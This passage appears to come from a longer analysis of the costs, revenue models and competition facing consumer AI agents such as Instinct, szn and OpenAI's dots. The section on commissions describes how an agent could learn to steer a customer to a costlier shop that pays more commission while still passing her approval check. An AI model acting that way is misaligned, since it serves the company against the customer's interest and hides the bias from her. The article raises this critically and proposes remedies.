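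Instinct was free, but new users needed an invitation. 虎嗅网's *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026) reported in October that someone had paid $300 for an invitation on eBay. Shinn said the number of users had been growing by 10% to 11% a day, which means it doubled about once a week. Demand for computing power grew at nearly the same rate, while new chip clusters took months to arrive. This fits the shortage The Information reported, and suggests Instinct was using invitations partly to ration computing power.

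Instinct's most widely shared success resembles the work Gupta has announced for szn. A couple who appeared on the big screen at the US Open tennis tournament wanted the footage. They gave Instinct their seat numbers, and over 18 hours it emailed the tournament, searched recordings, asked customer service and got the file from an editor. The story comes from the company's own promotion, but it shows that an agent with its own email address can sometimes get strangers to help.

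Instinct has also added a service that phones businesses, for example to book a restaurant that doesn't take online reservations or to sort out a cable bill. People who want an agent to call a repair shop for updates may therefore already have a free option, if they can get an invitation and accept the privacy terms that drew complaints in August.

By early December, Instinct had raised $1.35 billion in total, according to וייזברג (2026) in *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. Meta and SpaceXAI can pay for their agents out of much larger businesses. The September coverage mentions no funding for szn.

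### What each customer costs

Companies that rent a language model usually pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose each of the 25 steps in the pump order adds 4,000 tokens, mostly from web pages, and the software sends the model everything collected so far at every step. The model then has to process

4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 1.3 million tokens.

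At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the order costs $2.60, not counting the text the model writes. But 1.2 million of the 1.3 million tokens are repeats, and many suppliers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the total falls to $0.44.

Waiting for an email can cost an agent more than placing an order. An agent that checks a mailbox every 15 minutes makes 2,880 checks in a 30-day month. At 5,000 tokens each, the checks would cost $28.80 at the full price, even if no email arrived. A small model at a tenth of the price could do them for $2.88. Running the model only when a message comes in could save even more, and this would suit szn because repair shops would write to its own mailbox.

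Shinn expects background work to use more than 90% of an agent's tokens, and total demand to be 100 to 1,000 times that of chatbots. This forecast comes from someone raising money for such an agent, but Instinct already acts on it by dividing work among several models and processing background tasks in batches. Shinn says a free service would be unaffordable if it rented the most advanced models for everything.

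OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a reporter that dots also needed a lot of computing power, which was one reason OpenAI first limited them to Pro subscribers. Pro starts at $100 a month. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that OpenAI added dots to the $20 plan about two months later at no extra charge and credited improvements in efficiency. Falling costs would help szn, but they also let its competitors lower their prices.

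Messaging fees come on top of this. Product Hunt's *Comms*, a listing for a service that connects agents to iMessage, puts the usual price of a business line at more than $225 a month. Comms benefits from quoting a high figure because it advertises its own service at a flat $50 after a free allowance of 3,000 messages a month. Even $50 would be far too much if szn needed a separate line for every customer. If 100 customers shared a line, it would cost 50 cents each, but their assistants would not have their own iMessage numbers. Gupta could avoid this problem by giving each assistant an ordinary phone number and messaging customers through a shared iMessage account.

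### Where the income could come from

A subscription is the simplest source of income, but szn would have to compete with Muse, which is free, and with dots, which are bundled with ChatGPT's other features. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts, by early December. Many of szn's potential customers may already be paying for a competitor.

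David Pawlan, whose site tracks the 122 assistants, thinks most consumers care less about saving time than about getting "free money", such as a refund when a flight gets cheaper. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a similar benefit, in which a dot notices that a recently bought TV is on sale for $300 less and asks permission to request the difference. szn could make a similar offer if it were good at comparing prices. However, a customer paying $20 a month and saving $10 on each purchase would need to make two purchases a month to break even.

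Shops could also pay szn a commission on each sale or a fee for prominent placement. A commission on ordinary goods may not bring in much. At 3%, an $80 order would earn szn $2.40. Computing would cost $0.44 and refunds for the agent's mistakes might cost $1.60, leaving $0.36 for staff, payment fees and everything else.

Travel pays better. Shinn said that high-end hotels were willing to give Instinct 20% to 30% of a valid booking, or $120 to $180 on a $600 stay. He put Instinct's transactions at more than $1 billion a year, and about half of them came from travel. It is unclear how much commission Instinct already collects. A small company in szn's position might reasonably concentrate on hotels and help customers buy items such as dishwasher pumps only occasionally, as a favour.

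Commissions also arrive late. Shinn said about 40% of Instinct's users linked a credit card after roughly three weeks. szn would have to pay for computing and messages during those weeks, and some customers might never buy anything through it.

### How commissions can work against the customer

Shinn rejects advertising because an agent that is cleverer than its user and serves advertisers could become dangerously persuasive. Shinn would rather earn money from transactions, as Apple Pay and American Express do. But Apple Pay processes a payment after the customer has chosen a shop, whereas an agent often chooses the shop itself.

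In the pump order, the best offer was the manufacturer's part for $79. Suppose that shop pays szn a 3% commission, or $2.37, and another shop sells the same part for $83 with a 10% commission, or $8.30. szn's company would earn $5.93 more from the second shop, and Dana would pay $4 more before tax. With 8% tax, the second shop's part would cost $89.64, which is within Dana's $90 limit. The approval request would show the right part at an acceptable price, so Dana would have no reason to refuse.

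The agent could come to favour shops that pay the company even if nobody there orders it to. If managers test two versions of the software and keep the one that earns more, they may gradually select for this behaviour. They may also build faster connections to shops that pay, so that the agent finds those offers first. It would then tend to favour them, because the models are biased towards early results.

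Charging every shop the same percentage would remove the incentive to favor shops that pay higher commissions, but the company would still earn more from expensive goods. A flat fee per order would fix that too, but the company would still earn money for selling Dana a pump and nothing for suggesting a free check for a blocked hose.

szn could reduce the conflict by keeping commission rates out of the software that ranks offers, or by passing the commission on to the customer. It could also show the commission in each approval request. Disclosure alone would be the weakest of these measures, because Dana would need to see the rejected offers to know whether the commission had made a difference.

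Subscriptions create a different conflict of interest. A company that collects $20 regardless of use makes more money when its agent does less, so it may use a cheaper model or compare fewer shops. Plans that charge more for higher usage limits are a common answer, though they make customers hesitate before asking for small things. A subscription still seems better for shopping because customers can more easily notice when an agent does too little than when it is biased.

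### The close fit with Apple's services

Instinct and dots also work in iMessage, so szn is more distinctive for Gupta's plan to have it work with Notes, Find My and iCloud files. Instinct overlaps with part of that plan, since Dotson reports that it can use a location shared through iMessage to recognise when its user arrives somewhere and make suggestions. This makes szn's promised support for Find My more believable, because another outside company has found some way to receive locations from Apple users.

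#### Why it could be an advantage

Many iPhone owners already keep their lists and documents in Apple's apps. A family with a grocery list in a shared note could invite szn and ask it to order everything on the list every Friday. Everyone would keep editing the same note without having to learn a new way to keep a list.

An assistant in Messages could work on iPhones that do not support Apple's newest AI features. At launch in 2024, Apple Intelligence required an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model. szn could also appeal to people in the European Union while Apple withholds the new Siri there, if Gupta offers it in the EU and meets the rules.

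szn works with only a few Apple services, while Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). To win over someone who also uses Gmail and Slack, szn would have to handle those Apple services noticeably better than its competitors do.

#### Why Siri could match it

In iOS 27, Siri can carry out some actions inside apps and draft messages in the user's own style, as 凤凰网 reported. It does this through App Intents, a framework that developers use to tell the system what their apps can do. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) describes it as the only way for apps to connect to the new Siri, which uses Google's Gemini models. An order for coffee filters could work like this:

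1. The shop's developers define an "order product" action in their app, with fields for the product, quantity and address.
2. The user asks Siri for more filters.
3. Siri matches the request to the action and fills in the fields from the request and the information it has about the user.
4. The app places the order, after asking for confirmation if the developers or Apple require it.

Siri would not have to read web pages or guess which button to click, so it should be faster and more reliable than a browser agent. Apple can also connect Siri to Notes and the phone's location without asking users to invite another account. Siri needs no relay and cannot lose access to iMessage in a dispute with Apple.

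Siri can use an action only if a developer has built it and the user has the app. Apple gave developers two to three years to move from its older framework to App Intents, so many apps may take a while to offer useful actions. If a small dealer in dishwasher parts has no app, szn could still try its website or email the dealer.

The case for Siri is stronger when a task depends mainly on a person's own notes, files and location, because Apple can improve Siri's access to them whenever it likes. szn faces less competition from Siri on tasks that involve outside businesses, because no report describes Siri writing to a repair shop from its own address and waiting for the answer. Instinct is szn's closest competitor for those tasks.
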